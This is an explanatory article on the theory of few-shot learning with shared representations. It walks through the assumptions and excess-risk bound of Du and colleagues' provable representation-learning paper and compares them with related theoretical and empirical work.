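# "Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably" (Du, Hu, Kakade, Lee and Lei): how shared features reduce the data a new task needs

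## The problem: learning a new task from few examples

Few-shot learning is machine learning for tasks with only a handful of labelled examples. Usually, a system first learns from related tasks with plenty of data how to turn raw inputs into useful features, then uses those features to learn the new task. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du et al., 2021) identifies conditions under which this approach provably helps, and works out how many fewer examples the new task needs. The paper is purely theoretical and contains no experiments. Simon Du, Wei Hu, Sham Kakade, Jason D. Lee and Qi Lei first posted it in February 2020 and presented it as a poster at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

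### An example from image recognition

Suppose an engineer trains a deep network, a ResNet, to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of about a million images sorted into 1,000 classes. The network's last layer is a linear classifier, and the layers below it turn a photograph into a list of numbers. The engineer then replaces the last layer and trains only the new one on another dataset, VOC07, which has 20 classes of everyday objects. This training uses between one and eight photographs per class. Du (2021), in the seminar slides *Provable Representation Learning*, reports scores of 50% to 80% for this procedure. Without the ImageNet features, the scores are 5% to 10%, which is close to guessing.

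Those ranges match a table in *Prototypical Contrastive Learning of Unsupervised Representations* (2020). In it, an ImageNet-trained ResNet scored 54.3 on VOC07 with one example per class, 67.8 with two, 73.9 with four and 79.6 with eight. The same network with random weights stayed at about 8 regardless of the number of examples. The test follows a set-up from *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), which trained linear classifiers on frozen features while varying the number of positive examples per class. The scores are mean average precision rather than accuracy, and measure how reliably a classifier ranks photographs that contain an object above photographs that do not. A linear classifier on random features may be a weaker baseline than a whole network trained on the new photographs, but the gap is still very large. On Places205, a harder scene-recognition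 dataset with 205 classes, the ImageNet features gave 14.9% accuracy with one example per class and 32.1% with eight, against 0.7% for random features.

These figures are now dated. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear classifier on frozen features from DINOv3, a network that learns from images without labels. Averaged over 11 datasets, it reached 62.0% accuracy with one example per class and 83.1% with eight. With features from a different network, and with the class names as extra evidence, they reached 87.1% from one example per class. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier figures because the datasets differ. But the basic approach is the same, and Bensaid and colleagues attribute most of their improvement to better features and little to cleverer ways of adapting them.

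### Tasks, representation and heads

Du and colleagues reduce the recipe to a statistical problem. There are $T$ *source tasks*, each with $n_1$ labelled examples, and one *target task* with $n_2$ examples, where $n_2$ is much smaller than $n_1$. An input $x$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, and the output $y$ is a single number. In the ImageNet case, a source task might be to decide whether a photograph shows a beagle, with the pixels as $x$ and the answer as $y$.

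A *representation* is a function $\phi$ that turns the $d$ raw numbers into $k$ features, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. All tasks share $\phi$, but each task $t$ has its own *head*, a vector $w_t$ of $k$ weights. The prediction for an input $x$ is the weighted sum of its features, $\langle w_t, \phi(x)\rangle$.

Learning then takes two stages. In the first, the learner looks for the one representation and the $T$ heads that together fit all the source data best, by least squares:

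$$\min_{\phi\in\Phi,\; w_1,\dots,w_T}\;\frac{1}{2n_1T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\big(y_{t,i}-\langle w_t,\phi(x_{t,i})\rangle\big)^2 .$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of representations under consideration, for instance all linear maps from $d$ numbers to $k$, or all neural networks of a given shape. Call the winning representation $\hat\phi$. In the second stage the learner freezes $\hat\phi$, discards the source heads, and fits a new head on the target data:

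$$\min_{w\in\mathbb{R}^k}\;\frac{1}{2n_2}\sum_{i=1}^{n_2}\big(y_{T+1,i}-\langle w,\hat\phi(x_{T+1,i})\rangle\big)^2 .$$

In conference slides with the same title as the paper, Lei describes the practical version as training a deep network, keeping the body, and retraining the head on the new data. The second stage is ordinary linear regression with $k$ unknowns, which is easy. The first is harder because the unknown features and unknown heads multiply each other, which makes the problem non-convex. The main bounds assume the exact minimiser has been found and cover only its statistical error, which comes from fitting a finite sample.

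None of this can help unless the tasks really have something in common. Du and colleagues assume that a true representation $\phi^*$ exists and that every task, the target included, produces its data as

$$y=\langle w_t^*,\phi^*(x)\rangle+z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where the noise $z$ is independent of $x$. The inputs themselves may follow a different distribution in each task. This is a strong assumption. It leaves no room for a target task that depends slightly on something outside the $k$ shared features, and in practice most tasks probably do.

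Since nobody can predict the noise, even a perfect learner makes errors. The quantity of interest is therefore the *excess risk*, the amount by which the learned predictor's expected error on new data exceeds that of the best possible predictor. Under the data model the noise cancels and what remains is

$$\mathrm{ER}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\big(\langle\hat w_{T+1},\hat\phi(x)\rangle-\langle w^*_{T+1},\phi^*(x)\rangle\big)^2\Big].$$

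The *sample complexity* of a task is the number of examples it takes to bring the excess risk below some chosen level.

Applying any invertible linear map to the $k$ features and undoing it in the heads leaves every prediction unchanged. The data can therefore determine only the space of functions that the features span, not the individual features. Here, "learning the representation" means finding that space.

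### The cost of starting from scratch

The natural comparison is a learner who ignores the source tasks and runs linear regression on the $d$ raw numbers. The excess risk then scales as $\sigma^2 d/n_2$, and there is no way around this without further knowledge. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that when the true relation is linear, ordinary least squares has the best worst-case guarantee of any method, for every distribution of inputs. He also showed that this best guarantee can never fall below $\sigma^2 d/(n-d+1)$ with $n$ examples. For Gaussian inputs the risk of least squares is $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$, almost the same. (He leaves out the factor ½.)

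Suppose there are $d=1000$ raw inputs and $k=10$ features, the noise variance is 1, and the target excess risk is 0.1. By the Gaussian formula, a learner who starts from scratch needs 11,001 examples, while one who already knows the ten right features needs 111. With eight examples, the first learner has far fewer equations than unknowns, and the worst-case error is unbounded.

The first learner can't exploit the fact that ten features are enough if the features are linear and it has only one task. A linear task is one weight vector in $d$ dimensions, and any single vector lies in some ten-dimensional subspace, so the assumption doesn't rule out any weight vector. The learner has to compare several tasks to find the subspace they share.

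The saving therefore has to come from the source data, which raises the question of how much is needed to find the features. All $n_1T$ source examples carry information about the shared representation. Ideally, the error due to an imperfect representation would fall as $1/(n_1T)$, so that a learner could make up for few tasks with many examples of each, or the reverse. Theory before 2020 did not establish this rate.

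### Tasks drawn at random

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) gave the first theoretical analysis. It assumes that tasks come from an *environment*, a probability distribution over learning problems. In one of its examples, character recognition, telling A from all other characters is one task and telling B from all other characters is another, and a preprocessing step that removes small rotations would help with all of them. The learner draws source tasks independently from the environment and sees some examples of each. The goal is for what it learns to help with a new task from the same environment.

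For features that come from a neural network with $W$ weights, Baxter proved a guarantee of accuracy $\varepsilon$ under two conditions. In the notation used here, and leaving out logarithms and constants, they are

$$T\gtrsim\frac{W}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_1\gtrsim\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(k+\frac{W}{T}\Big).$$

Under the second condition, the number of examples needed per task falls as the number of tasks grows, approaching what a learner who already knows the features would need. The first condition is a problem because it does not involve $n_1$, so extra examples of each source task do not reduce the number of tasks required. For a network with a million weights and accuracy $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that number would be something like a hundred million. If some representation fits all the tasks perfectly, $1/\varepsilon^2$ improves to $1/\varepsilon$, but the condition still does not involve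 $n_1$.

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2016), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, sharpened the analysis, and their two main theorems, side by side, show where the source examples lose their value. The first theorem concerns performance on the source tasks themselves. There the cost of learning the representation is typically of order $1/\sqrt{n_1T}$, so pooling works. The second concerns a new task from the same environment. In it the representation term is proportional to

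$$\frac{G}{T\sqrt{n_1}},$$

where $G$ measures how well the available features can fit pure noise on the source inputs. For many classes of features $G$ grows as $\sqrt{n_1T}$. Substitute that, and $n_1$ cancels, leaving $1/\sqrt T$. Du and colleagues summarise the result as a bound of order $1/\sqrt T+1/\sqrt{n_2}$. Maurer and his coauthors used the same number of examples for source and target tasks, which is why ICLR Blog Track's *Understanding Few-Shot Multi-Task Representation Learning Theory* (2022) writes the second term with $n_1$ instead.

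Maurer and colleagues explain, in a remark after their second theorem, why a better proof could not make this upper bound shrink as $n_1$ grows. If every task in an environment consists of one fixed input with one fixed output, the first example of a task reveals everything about it, and every later example is a copy. A learner with $T$ such tasks is therefore in the same position as someone learning one ordinary task from $T$ examples, whatever the value of $n_1$.

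The same thing happens in less artificial environments. Suppose most image tasks depend only on shape, but each task has probability $1/T$ of depending on colour. The chance that none of the $T$ source tasks depends on colour is $(1-1/T)^T$, which is close to $1/e$, or about 37% (36.6% for $T=100$). In that case, the learner has no reason to keep colour among its $k$ features, however many examples each source task has. If the target task then depends on colour, which has probability $1/T$, the learner makes an error of some fixed size. The average error from this is about $0.37/T$ times that size. It can occur even when the data model above holds, because the tasks in this example do share a representation, with colour as one of its features.

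The limit is worse if no single representation suits every task. Suppose a share $\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt T}$ of tasks need representation A, the rest need B, and the learner can keep only one. The number of A-tasks among $T$ random draws fluctuates by about $\sqrt T/2$, which is as large as A's expected lead over an even split. So roughly one time in six, most of the source tasks need B, and a learner that follows the majority fails on an extra $1/\sqrt T$ of future tasks compared with choosing A. More examples per task would show more reliably which representation each source task needs, but they would not correct the misleading count. This is the $1/\sqrt T$ barrier, which eases to $1/T$ when one representation suits every task.

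The difference matters at realistic scales. If each of ImageNet's thousand classes is a task with about a thousand photographs, $1/T$ is one in a thousand, while $1/(n_1T)$ is about one in a million. Under the $1/T$ rate, 999 of every 1,000 photographs in effect do nothing to improve the guarantee for a new task.

It is also doubtful that practitioners' tasks are random draws from a common distribution. Nobody drew the ImageNet classes at random from a distribution that would later produce VOC07. The barrier comes entirely from the chance that randomly drawn source tasks leave out something the target needs, so no proof can remove it while the random draw is the only link between tasks. One can, however, make a different assumption, such as that the source tasks are diverse enough to cover whatever the target requires, as Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan did at the same time for linear features.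 Du and colleagues accordingly keep the shared representation, drop the random draw, and ask which connections between tasks would let all $n_1T$ source examples count.

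## What the source tasks must cover

Du and colleagues replace the random draw with four conditions: all tasks share a representation, the source heads cover the whole feature space, the source inputs vary wherever the target inputs do, and the target head is not biased toward any direction. They also assume that extreme inputs are about as rare as under a normal distribution, though other conditions on the tails would also work.

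### A shared representation

The first condition, assumed in the data model already described, is that a single $\phi^*$ in $\Phi$ suits every task, including the target. Without such a function, features from the source tasks may be useless for the target. But two examples in Du's slides show that this condition is not enough.

In the first example, the source tasks are to distinguish cat breeds, and the target task is to tell cats from dogs. A representation that is good for all of these tasks exists, but a learner who has seen only cats may still end up with features that separate a Siamese from a Persian and are little help in recognizing dogs.

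In the other example, inputs are strings of 1,000 bits. Every source task depends only on the first 50, for instance on whether the tenth bit is 1, while the target is the sum of the first 100. The first 100 bits are a good representation for every task, so the condition holds with $k=100$. But a representation that keeps bits 1 to 50 and fills the other 50 places with bits 901 to 950 fits the source data equally well, however many source examples there are. If the bits are independent fair coin flips, the target has variance 25, and even the best head on this second representation leaves at least 12.5 of it unexplained.

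A real network trained on cat breeds would probably also pick up edges, fur and eyes, which help with dogs. But the source loss doesn't favour a network that keeps such features over one that discards them, and a guarantee has to cover every representation that fits the source data best.

Datta, Hengartner and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Insight into Meta-Learning via Predictor Subspace Characterization*, simulated tasks that share a representation only approximately. Each task had 100 coefficients, the sum of a part in a shared 10-dimensional subspace and a random part outside it. They call the size of the outside part "task diversity", which is nearly the opposite of the term's meaning here. The learner had 100 source tasks with 50 examples each. When the shared subspace held 92% of the coefficients' variance, predictions on a new task explained 92% of the variance in its outputs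 on average. When the subspace held 36%, the predictions explained 65%. Accuracy fell gradually, but the estimate of the subspace got much worse. In the least favourable settings, it typically missed at least one shared direction completely.

### Task diversity

The cat and bit-string examples fail because the source heads leave part of the feature space untouched. To rule this out, put the true source heads side by side in a matrix $W^*=[w_1^*,\dots,w_T^*]$ with $k$ rows and $T$ columns. *Task diversity* is the condition

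$$\sigma_k^2(W^*)=\min_{\|u\|=1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle w_t^*,u\rangle^2\;\ge\;\Omega\!\left(\frac Tk\right),$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the smallest singular value and $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. The sum measures how much the source tasks use the direction $u$ of the feature space, and the minimum picks out the direction they use least. Since every head has length about one, the $k$ squared singular values add up to about $T$ and average $T/k$. So the least-used direction must get at least a fixed fraction of the average.

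Du and colleagues describe this as equivalent to a bounded condition number, $\sigma_1(W^*)/\sigma_k(W^*)=O(1)$. A bounded condition number implies diversity, because if all the singular values are comparable, each is close to the average. The converse is true only if $k$ is treated as a constant. Suppose half of the heads point along the first feature and the other half spread evenly over all $k$. Then $\sigma_k^2=T/2k$, which is half the average, so the tasks are diverse. But the condition number is $\sqrt{k+1}$, which grows with $k$. Redundant tasks like these are wasteful, but they do no harm as long as the source tasks still cover every direction well enough.

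Diversity requires at least $k$ tasks. With fewer, some direction $u$ is perpendicular to every head, and the sum is zero. The main theorem requires $T\ge 2k$. In his slides, Du states the condition more simply, as $W^*$ having full rank $k$. Full rank guarantees that the source tasks contain some information about every direction, but the amount can be arbitrarily small.

Random heads are diverse with high probability if they come from a Gaussian distribution $\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$ whose largest and smallest variances, over all directions, have a bounded ratio. When all directions have the same variance, a standard approximation for random matrices gives

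$$\sigma_k^2(W^*)\approx\frac Tk\left(1-\sqrt{k/T}\right)^2 .$$

For $k=10$, the least-used direction is used about 9% as much as the average direction with 20 tasks, the theorem's minimum of $2k$. This rises to 47% with 100 tasks and 81% with 1,000. The minimum therefore gives that direction little coverage, and a practitioner would want many more tasks.

Unlike the random draw, this example requires the heads to come from a distribution that covers every direction. In the earlier example, where only one of the $T$ tasks depends on colour, the variance along the colour direction shrinks as $T$ grows, so the ratio of variances has no bound.

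### Covariance dominance

Diversity concerns what the tasks ask about their inputs, but the inputs themselves matter too. Take inputs with mean zero and let $\Sigma_t=\mathbb E[xx^\top]$ be their covariance matrix in task $t$. *Covariance dominance* requires a constant $c>0$ such that

$$\Sigma_t\succeq c\,\Sigma_{T+1}\qquad\text{for every source task } t,$$

which means that in every direction the source inputs have at least $c$ times the variance of the target inputs. If all tasks have the same input distribution, $c=1$.

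Suppose the source photographs come from a studio with steady lighting, where overall brightness has variance 0.01, and the target photographs come from outdoors, where it has variance 1. Then $c$ is at most 0.01. The source part of the risk bound is proportional to $1/c$, so it is at least a hundred times larger than with $c=1$, and the learner needs at least a hundred times as many source examples to bring it back down. This is because an error of $\delta$ in the learned predictor's weight on brightness adds only $0.01\,\delta^2$ to the squared error on source inputs, but $\delta^2$ on target inputs. The problem arises even if brightness is irrelevant to every task, because the learner can't find that out from photographs in which it hardly varies. If brightness never varies in the source photographs, $c=0$ and there is no guarantee.

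A single number $c$ is a crude summary, though. In ordinary linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, the error on the target is proportional to the sum, over all directions, of target variance divided by source variance. Suppose there are 1,000 directions, and this ratio is 100 for brightness and 1 for the rest. The sum is then $999+100=1{,}099$ instead of 1,000, an increase of about 10%. The bound gives a hundredfold increase because it treats every direction like the worst one, so the actual increase in the studio example is probably much smaller.

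Du and colleagues remark that the condition only needs to hold for a constant fraction of the source tasks, so a few studio collections among many outdoor ones would do no harm. The linear analysis by Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan from the same year makes a much stronger assumption, that every task's covariance is the identity matrix.

A post on the ICLR Blog Track suggests that practitioners might preprocess their data until the condition holds. Invertible linear preprocessing can't make it hold, because the same transformation on every task leaves $c$ unchanged, and a different one for each task would generally destroy the shared representation. Removing brightness from all the photographs would work, but only if no task needs brightness.

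### The target head

The last condition treats the target head $w_{T+1}^*$ as random, with a distribution $\nu$ that satisfies

$$\big\|\mathbb E_{w\sim\nu}[ww^\top]\big\|\le O\!\left(\frac1k\right).$$

This means that, averaged over possible targets, no direction in the feature space accounts for much more than $1/k$ of the target head's squared length. Each direction's share is exactly $1/k$ when the head is drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. If the target always depends on the first feature alone, that feature's share is 1, which is $k$ times too large.

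A user has one particular task in mind rather than a distribution of tasks. Du and colleagues say that the condition on the distribution can be dropped. The bound then holds for any fixed target head, but it can be up to $k$ times larger. The part that comes from the source data grows by a factor of $k$, and it includes a term of order $k^2/(cn_1)$, which extra source tasks don't reduce. The bound is larger because a fixed target may lie entirely along the direction that the source data determine worst, while a random one puts only about $1/k$ of its weight there.

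There is a subtlety in both conditions on the heads. An invertible linear map of the features, which the data can't detect, changes the singular values of $W^*$. By choosing the scales and directions of the features suitably, one can give any $W^*$ of rank $k$ a condition number of 1. So a statement about the singular values of $W^*$ means little until one says how the target uses the same features. Together, the two conditions imply that

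$$\mathbb E_{w\sim\nu}[ww^\top]\;\preceq\;C\cdot\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t^*w_t^{*\top}$$

for some constant $C$, and this comparison survives any invertible linear change of features. The source tasks must use each combination of features at least roughly in proportion to how much the target uses it.

### Diversity with nonlinear heads

Singular values only make sense for linear heads. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, gave a definition that covers other heads and loss functions, provided all tasks have the same input distribution. Take any rival representation $\phi'$ and refit the heads on top of it. Let $\bar d(\phi')$ be the resulting increase in expected loss over the true representation, averaged over the source tasks:

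$$\bar d(\phi')=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\inf_{f'}\mathbb E\big[\ell(f'(\phi'(x)),y)-\ell(f_t^*(\phi^*(x)),y)\big].$$

Let $d(\phi')$ be the same increase for the worst target in some set $\mathcal F_0$ of possible target heads. The source tasks are $(\nu,\varepsilon)$-*diverse* if every rival satisfies

$$d(\phi')\le\frac{\bar d(\phi')}{\nu}+\varepsilon ,$$

where $\nu$ is now a number and not a distribution. So any representation that does nearly as well as the true one on the source tasks must also do nearly as well on every target in the set. In the bit-string example, the representation with the wrong 50 bits has $\bar d=0$ but a large $d$, and no value of $\nu$ can close the gap.

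With linear heads and squared loss, $\nu$ is proportional to $\sigma_k^2(W^*)/T$, so the definition again depends on the smallest singular value. For heads of length one, this ratio is at most $1/k$, which matches the extra factor of $k$ for an arbitrary target in the other analysis.

The definition is harder to use when the heads are nonlinear. In one example, each task's output is its own increasing function of a weighted sum of the inputs that all tasks share. Tripuraneni and colleagues consider targets whose function is close to a weighted average of the source functions, and prove that $\nu$ is at least $1/T$. It can be this small because the target may coincide with a single source task, and averaging over $T$ tasks divides an error on that task by $T$. But their bound on the source error shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n_1T}$, and dividing that by $1/T$ gives $\sqrt{T/n_1}$, which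 grows with the number of tasks. They reply, reasonably, that the set of targets also grows, which makes the problem harder. Even so, the guarantee for any fixed target gets weaker as source tasks are added.

### Measuring and encouraging diversity

Practitioners cannot use any of these definitions to check whether a given collection of source tasks is diverse, because the true heads are unknown. In the early 2020s, two groups looked for substitutes, using networks that are small by current standards. Both worked on *meta-learning*, in which a system trains on many small tasks to learn new ones quickly.

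Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Few-Shot Learning through Multi-task Representation Learning Theory*, tracked the condition number of the learned heads in two methods, MAML and ProtoNet. MAML learns initial network weights that can be adapted to a new task in a few training steps. ProtoNet averages the features of each class's examples into a prototype and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype, so the prototypes act as heads. The condition number fell during ProtoNet's training and rose during MAML's on two image collections, miniImageNet and tieredImageNet.

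They then tried to force the condition to hold. For MAML, they added penalties on the condition number and squared size of the head matrix to the training loss. For ProtoNet, they rescaled every prototype to length one. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the change, on test tasks with five classes and either one or five labelled examples per class.

| Method and network | miniImageNet, 1 example | miniImageNet, 5 examples | tieredImageNet, 1 example | tieredImageNet, 5 examples |
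|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, four layers | 47.93 → 49.15 | 64.47 → 66.43 | 50.08 → 51.50 | 67.50 → 70.16 |
| MAML, ResNet-12 | 63.52 → 64.04 | 81.24 → 82.45 | 63.96 → 64.32 | 81.79 → 81.28 |
| ProtoNet, four layers | 49.53 → 50.29 | 65.10 → 67.13 | 51.95 → 54.05 | 71.61 → 71.84 |
| ProtoNet, ResNet-12 | 59.25 → 62.69 | 77.92 → 80.95 | 41.39 → 68.44 | 83.06 → 84.20 |

Accuracy rose in 15 of the 16 cases, usually by 0.2 to 3.5 percentage points. One case rose by 27 points, but its baseline score was so far below its neighbours' that the baseline run probably went wrong.

 

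Diversity probably doesn't explain these gains. ProtoNet had the better-conditioned heads, yet with the larger network and no penalty, MAML beat it on miniImageNet by 4.3 points with one example per class and 3.3 with five. Bouniot and colleagues also proved that for some badly conditioned $W^*$, a different representation fits the same data with heads whose condition number is near 1. They take this as a sign that training can enforce the diversity condition. But a network can lower the condition number by rescaling its features, which adds no information about the tasks. If no source task depends on colour, penalising the heads will not reveal that colour matters. The penalties may instead have worked as ordinary regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting noise.

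Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, measured the diversity of the tasks instead of the heads. They drew 500 five-class tasks from a benchmark and described each by a vector of how much each weight of a fixed network matters for that task. Their *diversity coefficient* is the average cosine distance between these vectors over all pairs. It was between 0.06 and 0.12 on the benchmarks miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, which they call low on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale is a little misleading because the vectors' entries can't be negative. Even two unrelated vectors with entries spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a distance of only about 0.25.

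They then compared MAML with the frozen-feature recipe that Du and his coauthors analyse, using a network trained on all the source classes. With the same architecture and optimiser, and five examples per class, MAML scored 62.4% on miniImageNet and the frozen network 60.1%, a difference within the margin of error. On synthetic tasks, the frozen network began to outperform MAML as the diversity coefficient rose. This fits the idea that frozen features do well when source tasks are diverse, but it doesn't test the condition on $W^*$, because the average distance can be high even when most of the feature space is uncovered. If half of the heads point along one feature and half along another, their average cosine distance is about 0.5, but with $k=10$, eight directions are missing and $\sigma_k=0$.

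In *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators*, Chemlal, Germain and colleagues (2026) learned shared features from 750 varied simulated physical systems, froze them, and used them to model the dynamics of 150 unseen systems. With 5,000 observations per new system, the average error was 0.261, compared with 0.297 for networks trained on each system separately. With 80,000, it was 0.075 compared with 0.115. This supports reusing features, but it can't show how much the variety of the source systems contributed, because the comparison doesn't include features learned from a less varied set.

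A more direct way to handle the unknown $W^*$ is to test the representation on each new task. Wang, Zhang and Vinayak (2025), in *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure*, study a learner that receives tasks one at a time, in any order, with no guarantee that the early ones are diverse. For each new task, the learner fits a head on the current representation using a few examples and checks whether the error is low enough. If it is, the learner moves on to the next task. Otherwise, it collects more data for the current task and relearns the representation from the first task and all the tasks that have failed the check so far.

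The number of failures is at most the *task-eluder dimension*, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of tasks in which each one adds information about the representation that the earlier ones did not provide. For linear features, this dimension is at most of order $k\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target excess risk. In simulations with 50 tasks and little noise, the algorithm learned the representation an average of 3 times for $k=3$, 5.1 for $k=5$ and 8 for $k=8$, or about once per feature.

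The check requires the learner to know the lowest achievable error for each task, or at least an upper limit on it. Otherwise a poor score could mean either a missing feature or noisy data, and Wang and colleagues prove that telling these apart in linear regression can take on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples. If a task fails the check, the learner needs a much larger sample from it, of a size that depends on $d$ and not just on $k$. Few-shot learning is therefore impossible for the tasks that need a feature the earlier ones did not cover.

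## The main bound, its proof and its limits

When the source tasks meet the conditions above, the new task needs a number of examples proportional to $k$ and not to $d$. Du and colleagues prove this first for linear features, $\phi(x)=B^\top x$, where $B$ is a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the examples, the two-stage learner satisfies

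$$\mathbb E_{w^*_{T+1}\sim\nu}[\mathrm{ER}]\;\lesssim\;\sigma^2\left(\frac{kd\,\log(\kappa n_1)}{c\,n_1T}+\frac{k+\log\frac1\delta}{n_2}\right).$$

The left side is the excess risk averaged over possible target heads, and $\lesssim$ means that the bound holds up to a constant factor. On the right, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $c$ is the constant from covariance dominance, and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the source inputs over all tasks and directions. The first term is the error from learning the representation. The matrix $B$ has $kd$ entries and there are $n_1T$ source examples, so apart from the logarithm this term is the usual ratio of unknowns to examples. The second term is the error from fitting $k$ weights to $n_2$ target examples.

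The theorem also requires $T$ and $d$ to be at least $2k$, $n_1$ to be well above $d+\log(T/\delta)$, $n_2$ to be well above $k+\log(1/\delta)$, and $cn_1$ to be at least $n_2$. Inputs with heavier tails than a normal distribution raise the requirements on $n_1$ and $n_2$.

Suppose $d=1000$, $k=10$, $T=100$, $n_1=5000$, $n_2=100$ and $\sigma^2=c=\kappa=1$. Ignoring constants, the source term is $10{,}000/500{,}000=0.02$, or about 0.17 with the logarithm, and the target term is 0.1. Without the source tasks, the rate $d/n_2$ gives 10. That is useless, because always predicting zero has an excess risk of only 0.5 if the outputs have variance 1 apart from the noise. Apart from the logarithm, the source term depends only on the product $n_1T$, so it would be the same for 200 tasks with 2,500 examples each. Under the random-draw assumption, extra examples per task could not compensate for having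 fewer tasks in this way.

The bound hides sizable constants. The proof requires each task's sample variance to be within 10% of the true variance in every direction, which for Gaussian inputs takes about $420d$ examples, or 420,000 per task here. With 5,000 examples per task, the sample variances lie between roughly 0.3 and 2.1 times the true ones. The argument still works, but with a worse constant.

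In a dataset like ImageNet, each photograph's label gives information about all 1,000 classes. Du and colleagues remark that, if the classes are diverse, the bound then holds with $n_1$ counting all the photographs and without $T$, which here is the number of classes.

### How the proof works

Let $\Theta^*=B^*W^*$ be the matrix whose columns are the true weight vectors of the source tasks, let $\hat\Theta$ be the fitted version, and let $\Delta=\hat\Theta-\Theta^*$. Since $\hat\Theta$ is the best fit to the training data, its squared error there is no larger than that of $\Theta^*$. Expanding the squares gives

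$$\sum_{t=1}^T\|X_t\Delta_t\|^2\;\le\;2\sum_{t=1}^T\langle z_t,X_t\Delta_t\rangle,$$

where $X_t$ holds the inputs of task $t$, $z_t$ its noise, and $\Delta_t$ is a column of $\Delta$. So the fit can be wrong only to the extent that its errors line up with the noise.

This is where the shared representation helps. Both $\hat\Theta$ and $\Theta^*$ have rank at most $k$, so $\Delta$ has rank at most $2k$, and all its columns lie in one subspace of dimension $2k$. If that subspace were fixed in advance, the errors could line up with only $2k$ directions of noise per task, which contribute about $2kT\sigma^2$ in total. But the learner chooses the subspace after seeing the noise. To allow for this, Du and colleagues lay a fine grid over all such subspaces and make the estimate hold at every grid point. The logarithm of the number of grid points is of order $kd\log(\kappa n_1)$, and the result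 is

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\|X_t\Delta_t\|^2\;\lesssim\;\sigma^2\Big(kT+kd\log(\kappa n_1)+\log\tfrac1\delta\Big).$$

In the worked example, the heads contribute 0.002 to the average squared error and the representation contributes 0.02, again leaving out the logarithm. Fitting each source task separately would give an error of $d/n_1=0.2$.

The next step shows that small errors on the source tasks imply good features. In each source task the fitted head is a least-squares fit on the learned features, so its error is the sum of two perpendicular parts, the noise that the head has fitted and the true signal that no head on those features could reproduce. The missed signal is therefore no larger than the whole error.

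To carry this over to the target, take the $k$ true features on target inputs, predict each as well as possible from the learned features, and let $D$ be the $k\times k$ covariance matrix of what is left over. A task with head $w$ then misses a signal of size $w^\top Dw$. Covariance dominance ensures that source task $t$ misses at least about $c$ times $w_t^{*\top}Dw_t^*$ per example. The requirement that $n_1$ be well above $d$ makes this true of the actual sample as well as on average. Adding up the tasks gives

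$$c\,n_1\,\sigma_k^2(W^*)\,\mathrm{tr}(D)\;\le\;c\,n_1\sum_{t=1}^Tw_t^{*\top}Dw_t^*\;\lesssim\;\sigma^2\Big(kT+kd\log(\kappa n_1)+\log\tfrac1\delta\Big).$$

The diversity condition applies to the left side of the inequality. If $\sigma_k^2(W^*)$ is at least of order $T/k$, the source tasks use every direction, so the learned features could not fit all the tasks well while missing much of any direction. Dividing through then bounds $\mathrm{tr}(D)$, the total missed variance of the $k$ features. Under the condition on the target head, the missed variance for a random target is only about $\mathrm{tr}(D)/k$, and this $1/k$ cancels the factor $k$ introduced by the diversity condition.

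This leaves the source term of the theorem plus $k/(cn_1)$, which comes from fitting the source heads. The requirement $cn_1\ge n_2$ keeps this extra term at most $k/n_2$. Fitting $k$ weights to $n_2$ noisy target examples adds $\sigma^2k/n_2$. Because the learner fixes its features before any target data arrive, the target sample only has to be accurate within the $2k$ dimensions spanned by the learned and true features, so $n_2$ has to exceed $k$ rather than $d$.

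### When one direction is rare

Suppose $T-1$ source tasks depend on one feature and a single task depends on another. Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, use this example to show how much uneven coverage matters. Here $k=2$ and $\sigma_k^2(W^*)=1$ however many tasks there are, whereas diversity asks for something of order $T/2$. The theorem doesn't apply, but the inequality above does, since it keeps $\sigma_k^2(W^*)$ explicit. For a random target it gives a source term of about

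$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d\log(\kappa n_1)+T}{c\,n_1}.$$

Here $d$ is no longer divided by $T$. With the sizes from the worked example and the logarithm left out, $d/n_1$ is 0.2, whereas the error would be 0.004 if the 100 tasks had covered both features evenly. Ordinary regression on the rare task alone would also give an error of 0.2. As expected, the other 99 tasks contribute nothing to learning the rare task's feature.

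It is less obvious whether the extra $T/n_1$, which makes the bound worse as tasks are added, is real. Cai and colleagues settle how fast any method can learn the shared subspace. They measure the error by the sine of the largest angle between the learned and true subspaces, and the square of this is comparable to an excess risk. Writing $\lambda=\sigma_k^2(W^*)/T$, they prove that the best achievable squared error is of order

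$$\frac{d}{\lambda\,n_1T}+\frac{d}{\lambda^2n_1^2T},$$

or 1 if that is smaller. In the rare-feature example $\lambda=1/T$, and the rate becomes $d/n_1+dT/n_1^2$. So some growth with $T$ is real, but it is slower than $T/n_1$ by a factor of $d/n_1$. With 10,000 tasks, the growing term is 0.4 instead of 2.

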